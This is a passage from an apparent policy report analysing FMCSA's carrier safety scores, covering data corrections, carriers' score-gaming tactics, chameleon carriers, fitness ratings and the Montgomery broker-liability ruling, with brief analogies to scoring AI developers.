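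These complaints mix up fraud with weak cases. A carrier that sends no evidence wastes the reviewer's time but has not forged anything. The Nebraska State Patrol told FMCSA that about a third of its requests came from paid third parties clogging the system with baseless claims, but one of its own lieutenants told Overdrive that Nebraska did not have the overload some other states did. Fines would probably deter small carriers with a real grievance and little paperwork more than they would deter professional filers, who could raise their fees to cover the risk.

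FMCSA lets states reject unsupported requests without a full review. This saves time but weakens the duty to give reasons. A state that closes a request for insufficient information has to say why and what the carrier should send, but does not have to name the decision-maker or list the evidence. FMCSA also lets each state decide what counts as sufficient. A state could therefore avoid fully explaining a difficult refusal by closing the request as incomplete. FMCSA could detect this by publishing how often each state closes requests this way.

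### What a court decision changes

If the officer did write a ticket, the court's decision can change the score under a 2014 FMCSA policy that the states must follow. For texting while driving, found in the past six months, the results would be:

| Court result | Severity weight | Points in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction on the original charge | 10 | 30 |
| Conviction on a different charge | 1 | 3 |
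| Dismissal or not guilty | Violation removed | 0 |

A dismissal removes the points. If it also leaves the carrier with only two inspections that found an Unsafe Driving violation, the carrier loses its percentile in that category.

The violation keeps its full weight until the carrier sends the court papers through DataQs and the state acts on them. States can put a request on hold while the court case is pending. One owner-driver told Overdrive that it could take six to eight months to get to court, and the new 21-day limit does not shorten that wait.

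Court decisions can be unclear. In one of FMCSA's examples from 2023, a court dismissed a speeding ticket but the driver paid court costs. The state argued that the costs were a punishment and therefore counted as a conviction. The carrier's points could depend entirely on that interpretation. FMCSA listed the case as one it might hear on appeal, but under the 2026 rules the state makes the final decision.

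A dismissal also does not prove that the violation never happened. A court may dismiss a ticket because the officer failed to appear, and FMCSA will then remove the violation even though the record may well have been accurate. Deferring to the courts is reasonable despite this, but it favours carriers that can afford to contest every ticket.

### When the record is true but the carrier was not to blame

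All these procedures are for carriers that think a record is wrong. Ordinary DataQs requests cannot help a carrier that accepts a crash record as accurate but objects that the crash was someone else's fault. FMCSA's 2023 notice gives the example of a carrier that wants a crash removed because its insurer found it not at fault. The crash stays, because the federal file records which vehicles were involved, regardless of fault. The carrier would have a case only if the crash was too minor to meet FMCSA's definition of a crash.

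A carrier that wants to dispute blame for a crash has to use the Crash Preventability Determination Program, which FMCSA has run since 2020 after a trial that began in 2017. Carriers submit these requests through DataQs too, but FMCSA decides them itself, so the states' new stages and deadlines do not apply. FMCSA asks whether a driver using normal judgement and foresight could have anticipated the crash and avoided it without risking another accident. This test is stricter than legal fault, so a crash can count as preventable even if the driver had the right of way, as long as the driver had plenty of time to brake.

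According to Overdrive, FMCSA accepts only certain types of crash. These include crashes where another vehicle hit the truck from behind, hit it while it was legally parked, or was going the wrong way. FMCSA also accepts suicides, collisions with animals, crashes caused by debris, and crashes where the other driver was drunk, asleep or distracted. In December 2024 it added several more types, such as a vehicle hitting the side of a truck travelling in the same direction. It also began to accept any other crash if a video shows how it happened, which gives an advantage to carriers with cameras in their trucks.

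The carrier must send the police report and can add videos, photographs or court documents. FMCSA then finds the crash Not Preventable, Preventable or, if the evidence is unclear, Undecided. It excludes only Not Preventable crashes from the Crash Indicator, but they remain on the carrier's public record with the finding next to them.

FMCSA received almost 40,000 of these requests between May 2020 and the end of 2022. About seven in ten involved an eligible type of crash, and FMCSA found the great majority of those crashes not preventable. The share would be lower across all truck crashes, because FMCSA chose types of crash that are usually the other party's fault, and carriers have little reason to submit crashes they expect it to find preventable.

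Carriers choose which crashes to submit for review, and this distorts comparisons between them. Suppose two carriers of the same size each have ten equally severe crashes, four of which they could not have prevented. The first carrier submits those four and FMCSA removes them. The second does not know about the programme, or has no one to do the paperwork. If the crashes happened at similar times, the first carrier's Crash Indicator measure is 40% lower than the second's, even though the two are equally safe. The second carrier's percentile may also worsen as FMCSA removes its competitors' crashes. An AI developer that could choose which of its incidents a reviewer examined would have the same advantage.

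FMCSA could remove this bias by reviewing every crash of the simplest types, such as those in which the truck was parked. That would be expensive, because reviewers would need the police report for each crash. Leaving out unpreventable crashes may improve fairness more than prediction. In 2015, before the programme began, FMCSA published an analysis in which weighting crashes by the carrier's role did not appear to improve predictions of future crashes.

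### Errors that no one asks to correct

DataQs corrects an error only if someone notices it and wants it fixed. South Carolina's guide, SCDPS's *DataQs*, lists missing inspections and missing crashes among the requests people can make. A carrier has good reason to request a missing clean inspection, because adding it would lower its score, but it has no reason to report a missing crash. DataQs will therefore do little to fill the gaps in the federal crash file. DataQs also cannot add a clean inspection if the inspector never wrote a report.

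Carriers do not complain when an inspector overlooks a bad brake or chooses a code with too low a severity weight. Suppose a carrier commits 100 violations. Inspectors miss 10 of them and record 10 that never happened, so the total is still 100. If the carrier successfully challenges all 10 false violations, its total falls to 90. Each correction was right, but the total is now too low, and the carrier looks better than an identical one that challenged nothing. Correcting only one kind of error can therefore make the ranking less accurate.

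Requests to correct a record assigned to the wrong carrier are a partial exception, because the record should move to the company that was involved. If the state cannot identify that company, the crash or inspection counts against no one. The first carrier's score is then correct, but the other company's record is incomplete.

DataQs also cannot help a carrier whose records are accurate but unusually harsh. Clark Freight's vice president described a truck with an unplugged electrical cable, which put several lamps out. The inspector recorded each lamp as a separate violation. The lamps were out, so the carrier had no factual error to correct, although a more lenient inspector might have written up only the cable. Carriers that mostly drive through states with strict inspectors also have no factual error to correct.

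To find both false and missed violations, FMCSA or the states would have to check records that no one has challenged. They could start where recordings already exist. Missouri, for example, could compare a few hundred randomly chosen videos with the inspection reports each year to estimate how often its officers record violations that did not happen and how often they miss visible ones.

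## How carriers can improve a score without becoming safer

Mistakes by police and inspectors can distort a carrier's score, but a carrier can also distort it on purpose. FMCSA files records under a registration number, adds up the bad ones and, in the SMS, divides by a measure of activity. A carrier can therefore improve its score without becoming safer by taking a new number, inflating its activity or keeping bad records out of the total. GAO has counted suspected cases of carriers taking new numbers, but the evidence for the other two tactics is much thinner.

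### Identity: starting again under a new number

In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered the bus company to stop operating two months earlier, but it had continued under a new identity. Regulators call such a company a chameleon carrier. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), FMCSA had no process for catching chameleons at the time. An owner could apply online with the old company's name, address and phone number and still get a new registration.

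In 2009, GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of ones FMCSA had shut down. Some owners barely hid the connection. One company in California still had the old company's brochures and business cards on its shop counter. The old company had lost its right to operate because it hadn't paid a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations.

For its 2012 study, GAO compared everyone who registered between 2005 and 2010 with all carriers registered since 1974. It looked for two things, a match and a motive. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) gives the formula for the match:

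match score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × social security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number (a commercial business identifier) + phone number + 0.5 × address

If each exact match counts as 1, a new company with the same name, officer and phone number as an old one scores 2, above the threshold of 1.5. The old company had a motive if it had gone bankrupt, had a crash that killed or injured someone, or received a fine, a shutdown order or an unsatisfactory rating. One applicant in 2008 matched an older carrier on six pieces of information, but GAO did not count it because the older carrier had no motive.

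GAO found 759 suspect applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Most of the increase came from growth in applications, since the suspect share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. Over the six years, 18% of the suspect carriers had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. The suspect carriers' crashes killed 217 people.

Some of the 1,136 may not have been chameleons, because owners also re-register after a divorce, a death or a move. To check for this, GAO compared older carriers with and without a motive and found that those with one were about twice as likely to match a new applicant. If innocent reasons were equally common in both groups, they would explain about half of the suspect matches.

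GAO will also have missed the more careful chameleon carriers, because an owner who forms a company with a new name, tax number and phone number scores only 0.5, even if the address and the person in charge stay the same.

The gap in crashes is also hard to interpret, because GAO counted carriers that crashed, not crashes per vehicle. Many new applicants soon leave the industry, and some never operate. A reincarnated company may have a full fleet on the road from its first day, so it would be more likely to have a crash even if it were no more careless than other new carriers.

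FMCSA shut down one North Carolina company in 2009 after rating it unsatisfactory. Reporters later found that it had reopened under a slightly different name and driven more than 2.2 million miles in a year. It had two crashes in that time, including a fatal one reportedly caused by a failed tyre. Individual cases like this don't show how often such things happen.

### Screening applicants, and the move to Motus

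After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began to vet every new for-hire bus company, and in 2009 it added household movers. By May 2011 it had vetted 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, and applicants had withdrawn another 594. Of the 3,002 household mover applicants, 527 switched to applying as freight carriers, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials suspected that some had switched to avoid vetting.

FMCSA tested GAO's match-and-motive method on 3,742 applications in 2013. It called the method generally successful but gave no error rates, which it planned to measure in a later study. According to GAO, FMCSA extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight carriers, in February 2016.

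In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation was still complaining that companies could "easily shed their negative safety records" and set up under new identities. The department was promoting Motus, its new registration system, so it had a reason to make the old system look bad. *FMCSA's Motus* (Dills, 2026) reports the department's estimate of "several thousand suspicious registration numbers". That estimate covers fraudulent carriers generally, so it is not comparable with GAO's count.

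Motus opened to carriers on 19 May 2026. According to FMCSA's Federal Register notice (FMCSA, 2026), applicants photograph a government identity document and scan their face with a phone. A contractor then checks the company's legal name, address, ownership and officials. About 800,000 existing registrants must also pass the identity check when they first log in.

These checks should stop people from registering under a stolen or invented name. They are less useful against an owner who uses their own passport to register a new company after FMCSA has closed the old one, because FMCSA still has to connect the two companies. It has promised that neither it nor its contractor will store applicants' information from the identity check, so it presumably cannot compare a new applicant's face with those of owners whose companies it has shut down. An owner could also register the new company in a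 relative's name.

A week after the new system launched, FMCSA's administrator announced that the agency had "officially locked the door on bad actors" (Dills, 2026, *'Milestone transition'*). By then, just over 13,000 carriers had claimed their numbers in the system, less than 2% of existing registrants.

Motus also caused trouble for honest carriers. Overdrive's *FMCSA suspends USDOT deactivations as Motus issues mount for carriers* describes a Wisconsin dairy haulier that tried to claim the number it had held for 24 years. Motus instead gave it a new number, which is what chameleon carriers try to get. By late August, more than 1,200 carriers had lost their operating authority over missing insurance although they had active policies on file. *FMCSA cleaning up Motus mess one carrier at a time* (Dills, 2026) reports that FMCSA restored 165 of them in the following week. The owner of a two-truck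 business was suspended for a month and learned that the suspension had ended from a lawyer who happened to look up the record.

*Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares two bills before Congress that target chameleon carriers, the SAFE Act and the REVOKE Act. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). Speed matters because these companies can reopen within weeks. But after the wrongful suspensions in Motus, carriers would have good reason to want an equally fast way to get a number back.

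The Truckload Carriers Association's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* estimates that FMCSA has ten or fewer senior investigators for complex cases such as chameleon carriers, and asks for 40.

An AI developer could use the same tactic by re-releasing a model with a poor score under a new name, if scores were assigned to models and not to companies.

### Denominator: overstated trucks and miles

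In Unsafe Driving and the Crash Indicator, FMCSA divides a carrier's points by the product of its average fleet size and a utilization factor. Both numbers are based mostly on the carrier's own figures. Suppose Tarn Freight, the invented carrier from earlier, has 60 points in Unsafe Driving and 11 tractor-trailers that each drive 100,000 miles a year.

| What Tarn reports | Points divided by | Measure | Change |
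|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 11 × 1.15 = 12.65 | 4.74 | |
| 160,000 miles per truck | 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 | 3.41 | 28% lower |
| 20 trucks, true total mileage | 20 × 1 = 20 | 3.00 | 37% lower |
| 20 trucks, 160,000 miles each | 20 × 1.6 = 32 | 1.88 | 60% lower |
| 210,000 miles per truck | 11 × 1 = 11 | 5.45 | 15% higher |

The last row shows the effect of FMCSA's main safeguard, the 200,000-mile limit. An owner who exaggerates mileage too much ends up with a worse measure than an honest owner. FMCSA also averages fleet size over three dates, so the nine imaginary trucks would lower the measure by only about 10% in the first month and take 18 months to have their full effect, whereas a false mileage figure takes effect as soon as FMCSA uses it.

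Fleets of smaller trucks can gain more by overstating their mileage. If a fleet's trucks each drive 20,000 miles a year and the fleet reports 60,000, the factor rises from 1 to 3 and the measure falls by two-thirds.

A mixed fleet could also change which factor applies. A fleet with seven tractor-trailers and three delivery trucks just meets the 70% minimum for a tractor-trailer fleet. Reporting one more delivery truck would put it below 70% and, at 100,000 miles per vehicle, raise its factor from 1.15 to 3. However, FMCSA would then rank it against other delivery fleets, which also benefit from the larger factor, so its percentile might not improve.

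This shows how much a carrier could gain by lying, but not how many carriers lie. The National Academies panel found mismatches between carriers' and investigators' mileage figures, which could come from outdated forms as well as from lying. Few carriers are checked, since the Truckload Carriers Association counts only 7,145 investigations in 2025, about one for every 100 carriers. Even after an investigation, a carrier could replace the investigator's figure by filing a new form, because FMCSA's published method uses the most recent positive mileage figure.

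### Numerator: fewer bad records

In the five categories where FMCSA divides by inspections, a carrier can lower its measure by adding clean inspections. Tarn's Vehicle Maintenance measure was 80 ÷ 19, or 4.21. If Tarn sent its newest truck to be inspected three times and it passed each time, the measure would fall to 80 ÷ 28, or 2.86, even though the worn tyres would still be on its other trucks.

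A single clean inspection can remove a carrier's percentile in Hours-of-Service Compliance. FMCSA drops a carrier from this category if it has had no violation there in the past 12 months and none at its latest relevant inspection. Suppose a carrier's last three inspections were 14, 16 and 18 months ago and all found violations. One clean inspection now would remove its percentile immediately. Without another inspection, it would keep the percentile for about six more months, until the oldest inspection expires and leaves it with too few inspections to be ranked.

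A carrier could improve its scores by avoiding inspectors. A driver who knows the brakes are bad could take a road without a weigh station, or wait until the station closes. A carrier loses its Unsafe Driving percentile once all its violations in that category are more than 12 months old, so a year without being caught is enough to remove it. The Hours-of-Service rule is better designed in this respect, because a year without inspections does not by itself remove the percentile. A carrier could also shift its work to states that inspect less often or less strictly, which would improve its scores in some categories without making its trucks safer.

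A carrier can avoid receiving a percentile by splitting its trucks between companies with separate registration numbers. Tarn has exactly five inspections with a maintenance violation, the minimum for a percentile. If it had run some of its trucks under a second company, and three of those inspections had gone to one company and two to the other, neither would have a percentile. Splitting two crashes between the companies would likewise leave each below the Crash Indicator's minimum of two. In 2012, GAO listed FMCSA's inability to stop carriers from obtaining several numbers as an obstacle to enforcement. But related companies are often legitimate. State officials told GAO that carriers lease trucks from each other and that their officers know each other professionally, so an auditor could easily suspect an honest business.

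A carrier, or a firm it pays, can file a correction request through DataQs for every violation, in the hope that some accurate ones will be removed. The evidence that this happens is anecdotal and consists mainly of complaints from Missouri, Nebraska and other states about baseless requests. We cannot tell from these complaints how many accurate violations the states removed.

For the first three of these tactics, the scoring rules show that they could work, but give no idea how common they are.

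### Telling gaming from improvement

A carrier that repairs its brakes, slows its drivers down or replaces a careless manager will usually get a better score, and it should. Having another company's crash removed from its file is also legitimate, because the correction makes the record more accurate. An action is gaming if it improves the score without reducing the risk of harm or correcting a false record.

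The same action can pass or fail this test. A carrier that asks an inspector to file a report after a clean inspection corrects a known gap in the data, but one that repeatedly sends its best truck for inspection makes the data less representative. Someone who buys a failed carrier's trucks and brings in new managers has a reasonable claim to a fresh start, while the old owner starting again with the same managers does not.

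A fleet that replaces every dead lamp but puts off brake repairs becomes slightly safer. However, its score may improve more than its crash risk does, because inspectors can easily see dead lamps.

### Which features allow each tactic, and what FMCSA has tested

| Tactic | Feature that allows it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| New registration | A new number starts with no record | Match-and-motive screening, which FMCSA tried in 2013 and extended to all applicants in 2016; identity checks in Motus since 2026 |
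| Overstated activity | Carriers report their own trucks and miles | The 200,000-mile limit, averaging of fleet size, and occasional investigations |
| Extra clean inspections | Every relevant inspection counts equally, whichever truck it covers | The minimum number of inspections with a violation limits who gets a percentile but does not stop dilution |
| Avoiding inspectors | Only a stop creates a record, and old violations expire | In Hours-of-Service, a carrier with a bad latest inspection can keep its percentile beyond 12 months |
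| Several registrations | Minimum records apply to each number separately | A 2012 rule that lets FMCSA merge the records of linked carriers |
| Bulk correction requests | Carriers challenge only the records that hurt them | States can reject requests that lack evidence |

Of these countermeasures, FMCSA's trial of applicant screening is the closest to a proper test, because the agency included known chameleons among the applications. Motus is too new to judge, and the evidence from its first months is mostly about whether honest carriers could log in. The 2012 rule is promising because it takes away the benefit of a second number instead of trying to prevent every registration. But FMCSA can only use it in an enforcement case, after showing that the companies are linked and set out to avoid the rules, so a shared yard and mechanic are not enough to merge two records.

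False mileage would be easier to investigate than most other tactics. Each year, FMCSA could pick a few hundred carriers at random, ask for odometer readings and maintenance records, and compare them with the mileage on the registration form. Honest errors should go in both directions, so if most errors improved the carrier's score, especially among carriers just below a threshold, FMCSA would have good evidence of gaming and a rough idea of how common it is.

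## Audit-based fitness ratings and the outside use of scores

An investigator who reads a carrier's maintenance and drug-testing files can find problems that a roadside inspector would never see. FMCSA bases its safety fitness ratings on such investigations, but the investigations take so much staff time that more than nine in ten carriers have no rating. Brokers, insurers and lawyers still want to know how safe those carriers are, and many of them use the roadside data instead.

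### From investigation to rating

Investigators visit the carrier or review its records remotely. FMCSA explains the scoring in the Federal Register's *Safety Fitness Determinations* (2023), a request for comment on the whole system. The agency groups its rules into six factors: general (including insurance), driver, operational (including driving hours), vehicle, hazardous materials, and accidents. A carrier gets one point in a factor for each acute violation and one for each critical violation, meaning a pattern found in at least 10% of the records checked. A critical violation of the hours-of-service rules counts for two points. The vehicle and accident factors also use data from the road.

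One point makes a factor conditional, and two make it unsatisfactory. The factors then determine the overall rating:

| Unsatisfactory factors | Conditional factors | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | Satisfactory |
| 0 | 3 or more | Conditional |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | Conditional |
| 1 | 3 or more | Unsatisfactory |
| 2 or more | Any number | Unsatisfactory |

Suppose an investigator checks 50 of Tarn Freight's hours-of-service records against one critical regulation. Five violations make a pattern, so Tarn gets two points and a Conditional rating, even if everything else is in order. With four violations, it would get no points and a Satisfactory rating. Luck affects this result, as it does roadside scores. If 8% of all Tarn's records break the rule, a random sample of 50 has a 37% chance of containing five or more violations. If 12% do, the sample has a 27% chance of containing fewer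 than five.

The formula is lenient in other ways. A carrier with one point for maintenance and one for drug testing has two conditional factors but is still rated Satisfactory. FMCSA's notice uses a carrier with problems in these two areas as an example of a Conditional rating, but that rating would require at least two points in one of them, or problems elsewhere. A Conditional carrier can also keep operating indefinitely.

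### How a carrier appeals

A carrier that thinks FMCSA made an error must list every factual and procedural issue in dispute and send its evidence. Under eCFR's *Safety Fitness Procedures* (2026), it has 90 days to file, but a carrier with a proposed Unsatisfactory rating should file within 15. FMCSA's decision, which is final within the agency, is then due within 45 days, or 30 if the carrier transports passengers or placarded hazardous materials. A carrier that files within 15 days should therefore get its answer just before it would have to shut down.

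A carrier that has fixed its problems can ask for a better rating at any time by describing what it changed. If the rating is Unsatisfactory, FMCSA has the same 30 or 45 days to reply. It can let most freight carriers operate for up to 60 extra days if they are making a good-faith effort, but it cannot do this for bus companies or carriers of placarded hazardous materials.

FMCSA has no deadline for reviewing an alleged error in a Conditional rating. This matters more than it used to, because a carrier can now lose its customers over a Conditional rating.

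Carriers have also won in court. In 1997, a federal appeals court vacated the Conditional rating of a carrier called MST Express. The law required FMCSA's predecessor to put its rating formula in the regulations, but the agency had only made the formula public. It added the formula to the regulations later that year.

### Why most carriers have no rating

In the 2019 fiscal year, the last before the pandemic, FMCSA and the states carried out 11,671 reviews, about one for every 49 active carriers. Only 4,849 led to a final rating: 2,701 Satisfactory, 1,842 Conditional and 306 Unsatisfactory. Many of the others were presumably focused reviews, which cover only some of the six factors. A focused review can lead to a Conditional or Unsatisfactory rating but never a Satisfactory one, so an unrated carrier that passes stays unrated.

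These results are a poor guide to the safety of unrated carriers, because FMCSA mostly investigates companies it has reason to suspect. An unrated carrier may also be unable to get a rating. The regulations list requests to change a rating, possible violations and complaints as grounds for a review, but not requests for a first rating.

In 2021, 646,777 of 690,091 interstate freight carriers (94%) had no safety rating, according to FMCSA figures in FreightWaves' *Feds told to start rating 'unrated' trucking companies for safety*. The share was still above 90% in 2026. Dills (2026), in *FMCSA safety ratings fall off a cliff*, reports that FMCSA finalized roughly 4,000 ratings in a typical year until the number dropped in 2025. At the old pace, rating the 646,777 carriers would take about 160 years, even if no new companies started and no old rating needed replacing. Asked about the drop, FMCSA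 said ratings are only one part of its enforcement work. It pointed to its action against chameleon carriers and companies without valid business addresses, and to its clean-up of the lists of approved driver trainers and electronic logging devices.

Many of the ratings are old. A Satisfactory rating lasts until the next review, and Brandon Wiseman, a trucking lawyer and safety consultant, wrote in FreightWaves that some from the 1980s and 1990s are still in effect. FMCSA has acknowledged that people may mistake an old Satisfactory rating for approval of the carrier's current operations.

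### Using roadside data to find carriers unfit

In January 2016, FMCSA proposed using data it already had to solve the coverage problem. It had been working on the idea since 2007, according to *FMCSA Makes Progress on Safety Fitness Rulemaking* (Cullen, 2015). Under the proposal, according to the FMCSA abstract, the agency could find a carrier unfit based on its roadside data in five of the seven SMS categories, an investigation, or a combination of the two. A single rating, "Unfit", would have replaced the three existing ratings.

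FMCSA planned to use each carrier's measure instead of its percentile, so a carrier would not have become unfit just because its competitors improved. For Tarn, that would have meant using its Vehicle Maintenance measure of 4.21 rather than its percentile of 74. Using measures also avoided a restriction in the FAST Act, passed a month earlier, which bars FMCSA from using percentiles or alerts in fitness decisions until the transport department's inspector general has made five certifications. In 2023, none had been issued. But a measure still depends on how strict the inspectors were, and that flaw is more serious when the score can close a company.

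Most safety groups and state enforcement agencies that commented supported the proposal, while many carriers, large and small, opposed it. In February 2017, a coalition of industry groups wrote to the transportation secretary that the plan relied on flawed data, which Congress had just ordered FMCSA to review and reform. *FMCSA Drops Safety Fitness Proposal; Leaves Door Open to Revisiting* (Cullen, 2017) reports that FMCSA withdrew the proposal the next month, citing the letter and the comments. FMCSA also wanted to wait for the National Academies review, which came out three months later and defended the SMS only as a way to choose carriers for intervention.

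In August 2023, FMCSA started again by asking 12 questions, without proposing a rule. It asked whether to keep the three ratings, use SMS measures as it had proposed in 2016, give carriers credit for safety technology, and give more weight to speeding and texting.

The answers on the number of ratings varied widely:

- The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance wanted a single "unfit" category.
- The Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), which represents freight brokers, wanted "fit" and "unfit".
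- Tesla, which makes an electric truck, wanted a five-point scale.
- The National Private Truck Council wanted to keep all three ratings. It feared that without a Conditional rating, carriers that now have one would have to stop operating until FMCSA could review them again.

A single "Unfit" rating would be enough for an agency that only wants to remove dangerous carriers. It would be less useful to customers than the present system, because a carrier that had passed an investigation would look the same as one FMCSA had never examined.

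FMCSA planned to publish a new proposal by the end of May 2026, according to Overdrive's *Trump regs agenda updates timelines for broker transparency, emergency braking, other rules*. The agency later moved the date to November, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions*. Trucksafe, Wiseman's consulting firm, notes that the agency is still considering how to use roadside inspections and whether to change the three ratings. FMCSA does not seem to have published the proposal by early December.

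### What Bluewire has agreed to build

Meanwhile, the transport department has hired Bluewire, a freight data company, to build a predictive model. Overdrive's *Safety ratings for all?* quotes a LinkedIn post by Bluewire's chief executive, Steve Bryan, that described the work as part of an effort to rate "every motor carrier operating under DOT authority".

The contract is much narrower than that. The Department of Transportation's *Predictive Modeling for Unrated Carriers* (2026), a notice published on 19 March, calls for a model that assigns an "Interim Risk Rating" to unrated carriers based in Mexico that have authority to operate in the border zone or to haul goods long-distance between Mexico and the United States. The department planned to give Bluewire the work without competition, and the contract period ended on 30 September. Federal Compass' *DOT Volpe National Transportation Systems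 Center Awarded Contracts*, a commercial listing of government contracts, lists an effective date of 2 April and an amount of $70,000. Overdrive quotes the contract as mentioning the thousands of new and unrated companies in the market too, but the contract's stated objective is limited to Mexican carriers.

Bryan told Overdrive that the department later asked Bluewire to continue the work for US carriers, with the aim of replacing today's ratings. This does not appear in the notice or the award listing. Bryan expected to deliver a model at the end of September but said the department would then have to take it to Congress and through rulemaking. Neither Bluewire nor the department appears to have announced a finished model since.

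Bluewire also sells information on carrier risk to brokers through a partnership with Highway, so it would have a commercial interest in an official rating built on its model. The department could reduce this problem by publishing the full method and testing it on crashes Bluewire had not seen.

### Scores outside the agency

The SMS website originally marked a carrier with a warning triangle in any category where it was over the threshold. The National Association of Small Trucking Companies (NASTC) and other groups sued because they feared that brokers, shippers and lawyers would treat the triangle like an Unsatisfactory rating. FMCSA settled in 2011 and added a disclaimer, which is still on the site, saying that the symbol does not imply a federal safety rating and that a carrier may operate unless it has an Unsatisfactory rating or has been ordered to stop.

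The disclaimer is accurate, but it does not help a broker choose between two carriers that are both allowed to operate, and it did not stop people from using the data. David Owen, NASTC's president, told Congress in 2026 that many brokers and shippers still use SMS data inappropriately and turn away safe carriers because of it. A disclaimer on an AI safety score would probably be just as easy to ignore if buyers had no better information.

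The FAST Act ended the public display of freight carriers' percentiles and alerts in December 2015. While FMCSA changed the site, it also took down data it could still legally display. Much of the underlying data is now public, and brokers increasingly buy private vetting services, some of which use that data to calculate their own scores.

Other companies score carriers on how their trucks are driven. FleetOwner's *CMT launches Freight Safety Intelligence to improve carrier selection* (2026) describes a product that shows brokers carriers' recent driving behaviour. FleetOwner's *TruckerCloud launches FleetFile crash risk score for commercial auto insurers* (2026) describes one that gives insurers scores for each vehicle and the whole fleet. Recent driving data may well predict crashes better than two-year-old violations do. But DataQs covers only government records, so a carrier that disputes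 a private score depends on the seller to correct it.

### The Montgomery decision

Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when another truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of a road in Illinois. The other driver worked for Caribe Transport II, a carrier that had got the load through C.H. Robinson, a large freight broker. Montgomery sued both the broker and the carrier. He argued that C.H. Robinson should have known Caribe was dangerous, because FMCSA had rated it Conditional and had allegedly found problems with its driver qualifications, driving hours, maintenance and crash rate.

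The lower courts dismissed the claim against the broker without deciding whether the broker had been careless. They relied on a 1994 federal law that stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers. The law makes an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this covered brokers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it did in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), decided on 14 May. The justices reasoned that a duty to take care in choosing a carrier concerns motor vehicles because it concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

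The decision lets Montgomery's claim go ahead, but he still has to prove that C.H. Robinson was negligent. The Court did not say whether hiring a carrier rated Conditional is careless, or how thoroughly a broker must check a carrier. Those questions depend on state law, and most states allow lawsuits for negligent selection of a contractor (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, wrote separately that brokers who act reasonably and choose reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves against lawsuits. He accepted that brokers may often struggle to compare carriers' safety, and that lawsuits and insurance could be expensive even for brokers who win. But he doubted that Congress meant to leave brokers without meaningful safety regulation, since federal rules require only that they choose a registered carrier.

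Before the decision, brokers in some parts of the country could get these cases dismissed early. They now have a strong reason to keep evidence that they checked each carrier, and a government rating is the most obvious evidence. Owner-drivers told Overdrive that C.H. Robinson had barred them from its loads because they had no rating. *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that intermediaries are moving towards established fleets they have already vetted. Pressure on brokers grew in August with a $604 million judgment, which Commercial Carrier Journal covers in *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026).

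Demand for ratings has therefore risen while FMCSA is issuing fewer of them. A broker that refuses all unrated carriers may protect itself in court without making the roads safer. It would turn away many careful small companies, and it could still hire a carrier whose Satisfactory rating is 30 years old.

### The dispute over publication

Most of those who want the government to publish more have to choose carriers themselves. Jennifer Mead, who runs the brokerage S2 International, told Dills that brokers have a responsibility to pick good carriers but should be able to get much of the information from the government. TIA has petitioned FMCSA for a federal standard for selecting carriers and a public list of high-risk ones. The National Industrial Transportation League, a shippers' group, argued in 2023 that many bad carriers would go out of business if the government told shippers not to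 use them. In the Montgomery case, Ohio and 28 other states argued that brokers who face liability for ignoring poor safety records will prefer safe carriers, but that incentive only works if brokers can see the records.

Some large carriers also want more ratings. The Trucking Alliance, a group of nine that includes J.B. Hunt and Schneider National, told FMCSA that a rating system that covers less than 10% of carriers was unacceptable, because brokers and shippers have to judge the rest by other means.

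Published roadside scores pose the greatest risk to small carriers. Owen recalled one of the SMS's designers telling him that the smallest fleets have too few accidents for FMCSA to measure them effectively. He objects to the roadside data but not to ratings as such, and he wants Congress to make FMCSA issue far more fitness ratings. He estimates that at least 40% of NASTC's 10,000 or more members have never had one.

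Wiseman opposes relying on either SMS percentiles or reviews. He argues that publishing the percentiles would label carriers with data that FMCSA has warned the public for years not to use this way, and that reviews reach too few carriers to be a substitute. Even TIA complained in 2023 that lawyers, insurers and the media misuse the existing ratings, causing huge verdicts and higher premiums. TIA's proposed list of high-risk carriers would be open to the same misuse.

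The two sides disagree partly because they care about different mistakes. High-risk carriers crash more as a group, but most of those in GAO's test had no crashes. A broker that books thousands of loads a year would probably be involved in fewer crashes if it avoided every carrier on a list of high-risk carriers, and it hardly matters to the broker that many of them would never have crashed. A carrier with three trucks could go out of business if it were listed by mistake, without the notice and the right to a review that come with an Unsatisfactory rating.

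Wiseman's alternative is a score from a neutral body that works like a credit bureau. The score would use crashes, serious inspection violations and, where possible, insurance losses, and it would show how much data it was based on. The proposal is modeled on a number that American construction firms receive based on their workers' injury claims. Many project owners will not let a firm bid if its number is too high, and small firms get the average for their type of work until they have enough history. A new or small carrier would likewise start at a neutral baseline, but it could take a voluntary audit to show sooner that it is safe. Accredited auditors would charge the same whether or not the carrier passed, and carriers could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

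Airlines already have an audit like this, and those that pass have had much lower accident rates than the rest of the industry. This may be partly because well-run airlines are more likely to pass.

Wiseman says that most types of violation in the SMS are too rare to predict crashes and that a score based on outcomes would avoid this weakness. But crashes are also too rare to tell small carriers apart. Inspections and insurance claims would add some information, but most small carriers' scores would still stay near the baseline for years. Brokers worried about lawsuits would then probably insist on the audit, so small carriers would have to pay for one to get any freight.

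## AI incident reports as the basis of a score

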